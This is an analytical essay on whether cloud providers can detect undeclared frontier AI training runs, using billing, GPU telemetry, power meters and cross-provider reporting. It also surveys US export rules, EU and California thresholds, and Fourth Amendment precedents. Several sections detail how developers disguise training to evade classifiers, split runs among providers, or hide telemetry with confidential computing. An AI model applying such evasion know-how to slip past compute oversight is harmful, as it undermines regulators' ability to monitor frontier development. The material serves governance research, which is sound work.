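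These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size takes about 130 million chip-hours, because they assume each chip does roughly half as much useful work as we assume here. An error of that size would rarely matter, since few customers are anywhere near the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer that spends $5 million a year can perform fewer than 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Even double that is below the EU's threshold.

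No provider would overlook a customer who spent $139 million in a month. The best-known developers make no secret of training models, and they rent or own whole clusters, so nobody needs a detector to find them. The hard cases are customers who rent enough chips but claim to be doing something else, and customers who divide a run among several providers so that no single bill looks large enough. (A developer that owns its data centre gets no bill at all.)

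### From the bill to the workload

A provider can use a customer's bill to work out how much computation the customer's chips could have done. Heim and colleagues call this the theoretical compute budget and contrast it with an empirical one, based on measurements of what the chips did. The provider can count operations on the chip, measure the data moving in and out of its memory, or estimate its activity from the power it draws. Power does not rise in strict proportion to work, so the provider would have to calibrate the power-based estimate for each kind of chip.

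Network records help a provider work out which machines belong to the same job. Two servers that exchange a lot of data are probably working on the same task, and traffic in and out of the cluster can show whether machines elsewhere took part.

Heim and colleagues rated how feasible a provider's various tasks were with the technology of early 2024:

| Task | Rating |
|---|---|
| Keeping records of customers and their usage | Highly feasible |
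| Verifying the identity of large customers | Likely feasible, with a rigorous process |
| Compute accounting | Feasible for large-scale training and inference |
| Workload classification | Likely feasible for large-scale training and inference |
| Checking which data or code a run used | Not possible without seeing customer content; confidential computing might change this |
| Cutting off a customer | Highly feasible |
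| Cutting off one particular model | Not possible without seeing customer content |

The rating for workload classification had less evidence behind it than the other ratings that matter for finding an undeclared run. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier, trained on records from an MIT computing cluster, that told AI workloads apart across ten model designs with 95 per cent accuracy. They doubt it would do as well in a commercial data centre. Researchers in such studies mostly ran the workloads themselves, on only a few kinds of hardware, so the examples were probably more uniform than customers' work. Heim and colleagues also think even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

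### What training looks like from outside

A language model handles text in short pieces called tokens. To use a finished model, the computer passes each token forward through the network once. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight contributed to the error, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. For a model with N weights, the usual estimates are:

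inference: about 2N operations per token

training: about 6N operations per token

For the same amount of text, training therefore needs about three times as much computing and energy as inference. A developer can spread the extra work out over time but cannot skip it, because the model does not learn without the backward pass. This helps with detection, but the provider does not know how many tokens a customer has processed, so a high total of computing or energy could come from training or from a lot of inference.

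A provider can learn more from how the work varies over time. In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a share of the data and then combine their results before any of them can continue. They therefore alternate between computing and waiting at the same time, in a cycle that takes about a second. Chips that serve a chatbot handle requests as users send them, so they don't share a cycle like this. A training cluster also exchanges little data with the internet while it works, whereas a popular chatbot sends and receives data constantly.

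These signs are all less stable than the constants in a mining program, because model designs and training methods change from year to year. A provider would have to keep updating its idea of what training looks like, as Heim and colleagues acknowledge.

### Reading the chips' own counters

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) report the most thorough test so far of whether such signs are enough. They took nine readings from each GPU once a second: how busy the chip and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing each way between the GPU and the rest of the computer. NVIDIA's standard management software supplies these figures without noticeably slowing the work. An earlier method using more detailed counters added at least 1,200 per cent to the running time.

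The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. In 421 of the training runs, they tried to disguise the training.

The classifier worked on short windows of each recording, usually 30 seconds long, and calculated 166 statistics for each, such as the average power and how regularly the power rose and fell. It then took a vote among 400 decision trees, each of which sorts windows by a series of yes-or-no questions about those statistics. The researchers never put windows from the same run in both the training data and the test data, because the classifier could otherwise have done well by recognising the run.

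The classifier labelled 98.2 per cent of the windows correctly. It caught 98.9 per cent of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training. Rahman and Tajdari present this as the result for undisguised work, but the windows came from 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they seem to include most of the disguised ones too. When the classifier learned from eight GPU models and was tested on the ninth, which was new to it, it was right more than 99 per cent of the time.

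It needed information about change over time to do this. In a separate experiment, Rahman and Tajdari compared training with 286 kinds of non-training work by a single measure, the number of operations the chip performs for each byte it fetches from memory. About 35 per cent of the non-training cases fell within the range typical of training, so a provider that relied on this measure alone would often mistake other work for training.

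Disguising the training lowered the detection rate. In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new ways to hide training and then retrained the classifier on them. The classifier learned to recognise every disguise it had seen. Its detection rate for unfamiliar disguises averaged about 95 per cent before the last round. In that round, the evader could study the classifier itself, and the rate ranged from 43 to 87 per cent.

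The retraining depends on someone finding the disguised runs. Victims of mining can give Google samples of the miners it missed, but nobody would report a hidden training run. A provider would have to invent disguises and test its own system against them, much as Rahman and Tajdari did, and it might still miss the ones that customers use.

The experiments were also small, using at most eight GPUs in one machine, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. The researchers expect larger runs to be easier to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much. Their results suggest the same, since the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs that used several GPUs, but nobody has published a comparable test on a large cluster. All the chips were NVIDIA's, so the results do not cover the AI chips that Google and Amazon design and rent out.

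Another gap is that the runs covered only ordinary training and the fine-tuning of existing models, not reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. Developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. Much of its computing goes into producing the attempts, which is inference, so a classifier with only the labels "training" and "inference" might well misclassify it.

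The provider also needs readings it can trust. Rahman and Tajdari assume a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware, as is the case when a customer rents a virtual machine. On bare metal, the customer also runs the operating system, so the provider would need some way to collect the readings without the customer being able to alter them.

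### Measuring the electricity supply

A power meter avoids that problem, because the customer does not control it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that needs only a record of the electricity entering a data centre. The detector is meant for an outside inspector who does not trust the operator. A cloud provider is better placed than such an inspector, since it owns the meters and could presumably put one on each customer's racks instead of measuring the whole building.

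The detector looks for the repeating pattern that training produces in power demand. In the paper's model, the chips compute at high power for 55 to 80 per cent of each cycle, and demand then drops by about 30 per cent while they exchange results. The length of the cycle drifts because chips overheat, parts wear out and networks become congested. In tests, a simple search for one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of perfectly regular runs, but only 23 per cent when the cycle length drifted substantially.

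Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method that engineers developed for sonar and astronomers now use to search for gravitational waves. It cuts a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame it measures how strongly the power oscillates at each of 23 frequencies. It then looks for the path through the frames that gives the highest score:

score = (total signal strength along the path − penalty for each change of frequency) ÷ number of frames

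Training scores high because its rhythm stands out in nearly every frame and usually shifts only slightly between frames. Inference also makes the power fluctuate, sometimes more than training does, but no single frequency stays strong for long. The detector reports training if the score passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that 1 per cent of windows without a main training run would pass by chance.

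At that setting, the detector caught at least 96 per cent of five-minute windows when the operator was not trying to hide. The meter can be simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 per cent. The readings that Rahman and Tajdari used are therefore too slow for this method, and their classifier probably relies on different evidence. A provider could use both methods, so a customer would have to evade both at once.

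All of these results come from simulated data. The training part follows a published model that other researchers built for studying electricity grids. They could check it only in general terms, because companies keep measurements of whole facilities private. Kimpson and colleagues built the inference part themselves and have not compared it with measurements from a real data centre. The 96 per cent figure shows that the method can distinguish one simulation from another, and it may well do worse on a real building. Cloud providers could test this on real data fairly easily, since they know what at least some of their own clusters were doing at any time.

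Kimpson and colleagues tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid a large share of the windows from their detector. In its strongest form it hid up to 73 per cent of them, but a full day of observation still exposed 87 per cent of the runs. In an experiment with a very small model, this disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 per cent. The same increase would raise the cost of the $139 million run to about $268 million, and the customer would stand out more in the provider's accounts. Nobody knows whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

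The detector responds to any regular cycle in power demand, which can come from large batches of inference or the chips' power-management circuits as well as from training. The cycle can also be hidden for an innocent reason, because swings in demand from training are a problem for the grid and some operators may install equipment to smooth them out. A meter between that equipment and the chips would still pick up the swings.

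### How many flags would be right

As with classifiers for abuse images, most of an accurate detector's flags can still be false when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a provider has 2,000 large customers, of whom ten have undeclared training runs and the rest are not training at all. If the rates from Rahman and Tajdari applied to customers, the provider would flag nine or ten of the customers with undeclared runs, along with about 61 who were not training (3.06 per cent of 1,990).

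Lawful training is a large part of cloud providers' business, so the table adds 600 customers who train lawfully.

| Situation | Undeclared runs flagged | Lawful training flagged | Non-training customers flagged | Share of flags that are undeclared runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else trains | 10 | 0 | 61 | 14% |
| 600 others train lawfully | 10 | 593 | 43 | 1.5% |
| The same, but all 600 have declared their training | 10 | 0 (the provider sets these customers aside) | 43 | 19% |

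In the middle row, only about one flag in 65 is an undeclared run. A better classifier would hardly help, since even a perfect one would flag 610 customers, of whom only ten have undeclared runs. Declarations help far more, because they let the provider rule out the training it already knows about. Google's hash matching avoids this problem because every copy of a listed abuse image is illegal. Google's reviewers rejected only about half a per cent of the items it flagged in the EU.

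Billing records help even more than the declarations. If only 20 of the 2,000 customers had used enough chip-hours to reach 10²⁶ operations, the provider could ignore the other 1,980 and would expect less than one false flag among those 20. It would make sense to check these records first and use the classifier only on customers who could have trained a frontier model.

The published error rates apply to 30-second windows, not to customers as these sums assume. A day has 2,880 such windows, so a provider that wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of them would raise about 88 false alarms per customer per day. If it acted on every alarm, it would soon suspect every customer. It could instead flag a customer only when most of a day's windows looked like training. That would remove nearly all the false alarms if the errors fell at random, but they probably do not. A customer whose ordinary work resembles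 training might trigger the classifier all day, while most others never did. The rate per customer could therefore be much lower than 3 per cent or somewhat higher, and only a trial on many real customers would show which.

If each of the 288 five-minute windows in a day has a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, about 94 per cent of innocent facilities would trigger at least one that day. Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the windows into a single running score for each run and set a stricter threshold for it. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. The test assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which may not hold in a real building where the same odd machine runs for weeks.

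Whatever the rate, someone has to deal with the flags. A reviewer can look at a suspected abuse image, but a provider that has promised not to read its customers' content can only ask customers what they are doing. Heim and colleagues suggest, roughly, that the provider identify customers who rent suitable hardware, ask them to declare what it is for, compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and investigate further where the result is uncertain. For a few dozen customers, a provider could make these inquiries by telephone.

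### Runs split between providers

Banks must report large transactions, and some criminals split up their transfers to stay below the reporting threshold. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, consider AI developers splitting up training runs in the same way. A developer might start training with one provider and continue with another, or use several at the same time.

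Suppose a developer divides the run of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers. Each rents out 20,000 chips for 29 days, collects about $28 million and counts 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Even with perfect records, no provider would find a run above 10²⁶. Anyone who could add the five records together would see it, if the customer had used the same name with all five or the providers had established who was behind the different names.

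A provider can get some warning from its own records by watching the rate of use as well as the total. A customer who uses 100,000 chips for ten days and then leaves has performed only about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but would have reached 10²⁶ within a month at that rate. Heim and colleagues recommend recording both figures for this reason. The rate is less helpful if the developer uses five providers at the same time, because each sees only a fifth of it.

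Seferis and Fist conclude that providers could detect most such attempts, given several assumptions. They assume that fewer than ten providers can host a frontier run, and that each of them records chip use, network traffic and similar usage data. They also assume that providers verify their customers' identities and report large workloads to one another or to a central body, perhaps with code numbers in place of names, and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. They do not claim that their system would stop a patient developer. They would count it as a success if hiding stretched the training to three years or more, because the model would be out of date by then.

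The assumption about shared reports is the weakest. Seferis and Fist say that providers have only partly put such sharing into practice, and they regard the remaining obstacles as political. According to CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, cloud providers in the United States have no binding obligation to verify their customers or to share that information with the government. The scheme also assumes that each provider can recognise training on its own machines. Fist also co-wrote *Governing Through the Cloud*, so the two papers' favourable views of feasibility are not independent.

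Technical change could weaken the other assumptions. Training across distant sites used to be impractical because the chips have to exchange so much data. Seferis and Fist describe newer methods that need about 500 times less communication, though researchers had demonstrated them only on models with up to about a billion weights, using four servers of eight GPUs each. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) takes the possibility more seriously and warns that developers could eventually train frontier models on scattered hardware, without a large data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also lists the loss of detectability as a risk.

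If those methods do work at the frontier, providers could no longer rely on a large bill as a sign of a training run. The power detector might also miss the run, because sites that exchange results less often might not share the steady rhythm it detects. The number of companies able to host part of a run would grow well beyond ten, and each would have to take part in the reporting.

### When the customer uses confidential computing

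An NVIDIA GPU in full confidential mode switches off its performance counters, and it is uncertain how many of the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used would still reach the provider. Temperature might, but the mode is designed to hide information like a detailed record of how busy the chip and its memory are.

The provider could still estimate the size of a run from its bills and electricity meters, and perhaps recognise the run's rhythm with the method Kimpson and colleagues propose. Confidential computing makes power measurements more valuable, but they are the ones nobody has yet tested on a real data centre.

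The customer could also supply the missing readings. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a protected part of the hardware could collect them and sign them with a key built into the chip, so that nobody, including the customer, could change them in transit. Their classifier could run in the same protected part and release only its result. Somebody would have to build the tools for this, and a provider could not use them to catch a customer who declined to cooperate.

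### Purpose, capability and legality

Even with perfect measurements, a provider could learn only that a customer had trained a model and roughly how much computing the training used, not what the model was for. A chatbot and a model of protein sequences may have the same design and be trained on the same chips, and their power and memory readings would then look much alike.

Nor would the measurements show what the model could do. The figure of 6N operations per token gives a simple estimate of a run's size:

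total operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A total of 10²⁶ operations could have trained a model with a trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens, or one with 200 billion weights on about 83 trillion. It could also have gone into a design that never worked. The result also depends heavily on the quality of the data and the training method, which don't affect the bill.

A provider cannot tell from the readings whether the training was legal. That depends on who the developer is, whether it has made any declaration the law requires, and where its data came from. The provider would have to check the customer's name against a register of declared runs, and only a government could require developers to be on it.

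## What have governments asked cloud providers to report about AI training?

The United States has come closest to making cloud providers report training runs. In 2023 the president ordered the Commerce Department to require such reports for foreign customers, and the department drafted a rule. The next president revoked the order before the rule took effect. The government then used export controls, which since November 2026 have limited the amount of computing power that data centres abroad may supply to Chinese companies. None of these measures required providers to scan their customers' machines.

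### The orders of 2021 and 2023

The first order was about hackers and did not mention AI. On his last full day in office, Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them and moving on before investigators could obtain the records. Providers would have to record each foreign customer's name, national identification number, address, payment method and IP addresses. The department could also restrict accounts from a country or person with a record of such attacks.

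Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended this to AI. It told the department to make US providers report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department was to decide which models counted. Until it did, the order covered training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster that was in one data centre, had very fast internal connections and had a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations per second, would reach that peak.

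The same order required companies that owned clusters of this size to report each cluster's location and computing power to the government. This requirement applied to cloud providers regardless of who their customers were, but it did not cover what customers used the clusters for.

### What the 2024 proposal would have required

The Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), combined the two orders in a draft rule on 29 January 2024. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required a US provider to report a transaction within 15 days if it knew the transaction could result in a foreign person training a model of the kind described in Biden's order. Foreign resellers of a US provider's computing would have had to report to that provider, which would have passed the report on. Providers would not have had to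 report on American customers, although American companies train many of the largest models.

The draft defined "knowledge" broadly. It included having reason to know and being aware of a high probability, and the government could infer that awareness if a provider had wilfully avoided the facts. This is much stricter for providers than the actual-knowledge test for CSAM. A provider that encouraged customers to use confidential computing so that it could deny knowing about their training would have been at some risk under the draft.

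The test for the model itself combined technical conditions with capabilities. The model had to be able to help with some part of a cyberattack, such as finding vulnerabilities, tricking people into revealing passwords or spreading disinformation. But nobody can test a model's capabilities before training starts. The draft therefore counted any model that met technical conditions the department would publish later, possibly including an amount of computing. In practice, providers would probably have compared the planned run with the published conditions, and the capability test would have mattered little.

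In one of the draft's examples, an American company would have to report an investment in a foreign developer if the investment included computing credits and the company had reason to believe the developer would use them to train such a model. Another example covered a training run that didn't meet the technical conditions at first but later seemed likely to.

Each report would have contained:

- the customer's legal name and address, and the people who ultimately owned or controlled it;
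- payment details, such as a card number, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet;
- email addresses, telephone numbers, and the internet addresses used to manage the account, with the time of each use;
- the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of AI chip;
- how the developer protected the model's weights, and any serious security breaches in the previous four years.

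A provider could supply most of this from its own records, but it could learn about the developer's security only by asking. Much of the report would therefore have been only as reliable as the developer's answers.

The draft required providers to report training runs but left detection to them. Each provider also had to certify its customer checks every year, and the certificate had to describe any tools it used to detect training runs and its procedures for identifying reportable ones. A provider without such tools could presumably have said so, but it would have been reluctant to, because the department could assess its compliance and recommend changes, and violations could bring civil or criminal penalties. BIS also asked the public which warning signs should create a presumption that a foreign customer was training a reportable model. A large number of chip-hours would have been an obvious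 choice.

### Objections, and the end of the reporting plan

Much of the criticism concerned the identity checks. When the department first asked for views in 2021, some respondents said that skilled hackers would get around any check, and others said that foreign customers would move to non-American providers. The think tank ITIF agreed with the aim of stopping foreign hackers but called the proposed solutions ineffective in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024). The trade group i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, expressed "grave concerns" about the draft, including its effect on people who value the privacy of their personal and commercial information.

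The privacy objection has some force because a provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them. The draft would have required providers to collect names, addresses, payment details and internet addresses from everyone who applied for an account, including Americans, but to verify only foreign applicants. Providers would have had to keep the verification records for two years after an account was closed or last used. However, BIS had left out the national identification numbers listed in the 2021 order because it considered collecting them too burdensome.

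This objection is much weaker against the training reports. Only a few customers can pay for a frontier training run, and a provider could require their details without asking anything of someone who rents one small server. By putting both duties in one rule, the department left the training reports open to every objection against the broader duty.

Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order, which had called for the training reports, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The department never issued a final rule. Trump's own 2021 order stayed in effect, so the department could still finalize the identity-check requirement.

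### Shenzhen University

While the draft was pending, journalists found a foreign customer of the kind it was meant to identify. Reuters (2024), in *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals to access high-end US chips, AI*, examined tender documents in public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 Chinese organisations had sought restricted US technology or cloud services. Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account, bought through a Chinese intermediary, that gave it access to NVIDIA's A100 and H100 chips. The United States does not allow companies to sell these chips to China, but renting them over the internet was not generally a violation at the time. AWS told Reuters that it complied with US law.

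The case is good evidence that a provider's direct customer may not be the real user. Checking only the intermediary would not have revealed the university, which is why the 2024 draft extended identity checks to foreign resellers. The case also shows that outsiders can sometimes find remote use of chips without the provider's records, at least when the customer is a public body that publishes tender documents, which a private company would not do.

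This case is poor evidence about detecting training. The documents did not specify the project, and there is no sign that AWS looked for such use and missed it. The amount was also tiny. Even at $2 per chip-hour, the money would have bought 14,000 chip-hours, enough for about 2 × 10²² operations, or one five-thousandth of the threshold in the 2023 order. A system for finding frontier training runs would correctly have ignored this customer.

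### Renting what a company may not buy

Export controls traditionally apply to things that cross a border, but if a Chinese company rents an American chip in Malaysia, the chip stays in Malaysia. BIS had therefore advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to its rules, because the provider does not ship or transmit anything controlled to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). One exception came in May 2025, when the agency warned exporters that they might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if they knew the provider would use them to train models for Chinese parties working on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

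Unusually, that guidance made the purpose of the training matter. A chip exporter could hardly learn that purpose from measurements and would have to rely on what it knew about the cloud provider's customers. BIS took a similar approach in January 2026, when it set conditions for exporting certain chips to China. One condition is that the recipient must use rigorous customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026).

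Members of Congress tried to regulate the use of rented chips by statute. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let BIS control remote access to a restricted item as well as its export. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) notes that the agency would decide which items, countries and uses to cover. So the bill would not itself require any provider to report a training run. The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. Supporters also disagreed with parts of the Senate text, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticised its definition of cloud services as too narrow.

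Two House members introduced a smaller bill, the Cloud Security Act, in June 2026. It would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). The bill would presumably loosen the Stored Communications Act's limits on such disclosures, without requiring providers to look for misuse or report it.

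### The rule of November 2026

Without waiting for the Senate, BIS announced an interim final rule on 15 November 2026 that took effect on publication four days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An interim final rule binds companies immediately, but the agency still accepts comments and may change it.

The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if the sender knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in any of 22 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed in trillions of operations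 per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s.

That is far below frontier scale. If each chip did 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as in the earlier example, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations and about one year to perform 10²⁵. Because the rule is based on the capacity a customer can use rather than the operations the customer has performed, a data centre can apply it from its contracts, before the work starts and without distinguishing training from inference.

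One exception does depend on the workload. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or content to users, don't need a licence, but that companies must report their use of this exception to BIS. The agency will therefore face a small version of the classification problem, because a customer could call its work a recommender system and use the same chips to train a language model, and neither the data centre nor BIS could tell the difference from the contract alone.

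Under the rule, an exporter is also expected to obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before shipping. A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it later starts providing this much computing to a restricted company. NVIDIA had begun policing its buyers itself, and NDTV Profit reported that NVIDIA would stop selling AI chips to those that rent more than half their GPUs to Chinese firms.

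A customer could try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several data centres. The rule adds up capacity across centres that share computing resources or workloads, so it would cover a single run spread over all of them. This would be hard to enforce if unrelated companies owned the centres.

It is less clear whether BIS has the legal authority for all this. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. BIS now also argues that an October 2023 rule, which restricted exports of chips "for an entity" headquartered in China, already covered renting them out. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) treats this as a surprising change, since companies had rented chips to Chinese customers for years, believing this was legal. Oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement,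 *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule.

The rule doesn't seem to cover a Chinese company that rents chips located in the United States, because nobody exports the chips. The sponsors of the Cloud Security Act worried about this kind of customer.

So far, enforcement of the chip controls has relied on ordinary investigation. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes an inquiry into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that provides computing to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting NVIDIA chips to China. The Commerce Department opened the inquiry in 2024, requested records from NVIDIA in 2025, and sent agents to inspect sites.

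### Thresholds for developers and for providers

Laws that set a threshold for the size of a training run now mostly place obligations on the developer. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires the larger developers to publish safety plans. Neither law requires cloud providers to report their customers' training runs.

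California nearly went further in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have required anyone who ran a large computing cluster to identify a customer renting enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether the customer intended to do so. The operator would also have needed the ability to shut down the customer's work promptly. These duties would have applied to American as well as foreign customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the legislature left these duties out of the successor bill.

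| Measure | Threshold | Who has the duty | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, foreign runs | 10²⁶ operations on a very large cluster | Cloud provider | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Commerce's 2024 proposal | Left to later rules | Cloud provider | Never made final |
| California Senate Bill 1047, cluster duties | Enough computing to train a covered model | Operator of the cluster | Vetoed in 2024 |
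| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Developer | In force |
| California Senate Bill 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Developer | In force |
| November 2026 export rule | About 760 H100s' worth of capacity for a restricted company | Chip exporter and data centre abroad | In force, open to comment |

The November rule also ended an export control on the weights of the most powerful models, which had used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that this control was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era system of worldwide chip licences that the Trump administration had already declined to enforce.

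### The precedent from banking

These measures have more in common with bank regulation than with abuse scanning. The 2024 draft used several ideas from banking, including written identification programmes and checks on anyone who owned at least 25 per cent of a customer. Egan and Heim (2023) made the comparison explicit in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which proposed that the US government set a computing threshold, adjust it as technology changes, and require providers to verify customers above it, keep records and report high-risk customers. A provider can suspend a customer's access at any time, whereas a government can hardly recall an exported chip.

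American banks file two main kinds of report. They must report every cash transaction above $10,000. They must also file a suspicious activity report if they know or have reason to suspect that a transaction involves crime, usually within 30 days of noticing it. Software flags unusual transactions, and employees judge which ones to report. A report based on chip-hours would resemble the first kind, while the Commerce Department's 2024 draft, with its broad definition of knowledge, was closer to the second.

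Suspicious activity reports have a mixed record. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade association for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In one year they had reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 reports, or roughly one report for every 25 alerts. Among institutions that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. The true share of useful reports is probably higher, because the association wants lighter rules and investigators can search the reports without contacting a bank. But banks face penalties for missing a crime and almost none for reporting an innocent customer, which encourages them to report too much, a problem the CSAM reporting system shares.

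A law that required providers to report suspicious training runs would encourage over-reporting, whereas a high threshold would limit it. A bank knows which crimes it is looking for, but a cloud provider would have to decide what makes a lawful activity suspicious. Because it could face criminal penalties, it would probably report every large foreign customer.

Compliance costs also fall disproportionately on small firms. The US Government Accountability Office's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) found that, among 11 banks studied, compliance took about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest, but less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. Identity checks on every account would probably burden small cloud providers disproportionately too. A duty limited to frontier training runs would barely affect them, since they have too few chips to host one.

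## Would a law ordering providers to scan for training runs survive in court?

A US law requiring cloud providers to report large training runs from their billing records would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but one requiring them to search customers' code and data probably would not. No US court has ruled on either kind of law, and the closest precedents are criminal cases about CSAM. EU law also makes it much harder to require a search of customers' content than a report based on billing records.

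### Why the courts allow voluntary scanning

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches by the government. To open someone's private papers, the police usually need a warrant, which a judge issues if there is good reason to expect evidence of a crime. The amendment does not restrict private companies. Under the private search doctrine, if a company searches a customer's files for its own reasons and hands over what it finds, the police may look at the same things without a warrant, provided they go no further than the company did.

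The Fourth Amendment applies to a company that searches as the government's agent. The Supreme Court has not set a clear test for when a company is an agent, so the federal appeals courts, or circuits, have made their own, several of which Lu describes. Some circuits ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits treat a company as an agent if it performed a public function, the government compelled the search, or the two cooperated.

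Scanning for CSAM has passed these tests fairly easily. In *Miller* (2020), the Sixth Circuit held that Google was not a government agent, because federal law required it to report the CSAM it knew about but did not require it to use hash matching. In *Bebris* (2021), the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement, which Lu calls conclusory, that it had "an independent business purpose" for scanning. It also accepted Microsoft's explanation that CSAM could seriously damage its reputation.

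The clause that frees providers from any duty to search helps protect their scanning from constitutional challenges. If Congress ordered providers to scan, defendants could argue that every match came from a warrantless government search.

A private organisation can also count as a governmental entity or agent. In *United States v. Ackerman*, Gorsuch (2016), then a Tenth Circuit judge, concluded that NCMEC was one or the other, although it is legally a private non-profit. Congress had given only NCMEC the duty to run the national reporting line, along with special powers to handle the material. AOL had stopped an email because its filter matched one of the four attached images, and NCMEC went further by opening the email and looking at all four. When the case returned, the Tenth Circuit (2020) noted that the first ruling had left "hard questions" open, including how much privacy people keep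 in data they give to a company.

This matters for proposals to have cloud companies send their records to a central body that looks for training runs split between providers. Congress could not avoid the Fourth Amendment just by making that body private. If a statute required it to collect the records and pass them to the authorities, a court might well treat it like NCMEC.

### Opening a file that nobody has viewed

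Google sometimes reports a hash match without an employee first looking at the file. Six circuits have decided whether the police may then open the file without a warrant. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits allow it, while the Second, Fourth and Ninth require a warrant.

The two most recent rulings, both from 2026, show why courts disagree. In *United States v. Lowers*, Thacker (2026) wrote the Fourth Circuit's opinion on a man who had put 156 files in a Google Drive account. All 156 matched the company's list, but Google's staff opened only 31 before reporting the account. Thacker held that a detective who later opened at least three of the other 125 needed a warrant. Google had presumably seen the same pictures in a stranger's account, but searching one person's files does not reduce anyone else's right to privacy. The detective also learned what the pictures showed, which she could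 not have learned from a string of letters and numbers.

Four months later, Newsom (2026) reached the opposite result for the Eleventh Circuit in *United States v. Brillhart*. Google had reported four files from the defendant's email accounts, and its staff had looked at three. Newsom held that the police could open the fourth because a Google employee had already examined and classified an identical file. The opinion treats a hash as a transformation of a file's contents rather than a label describing them, so the officer who opened the file learned nothing important beyond what Google had already established.

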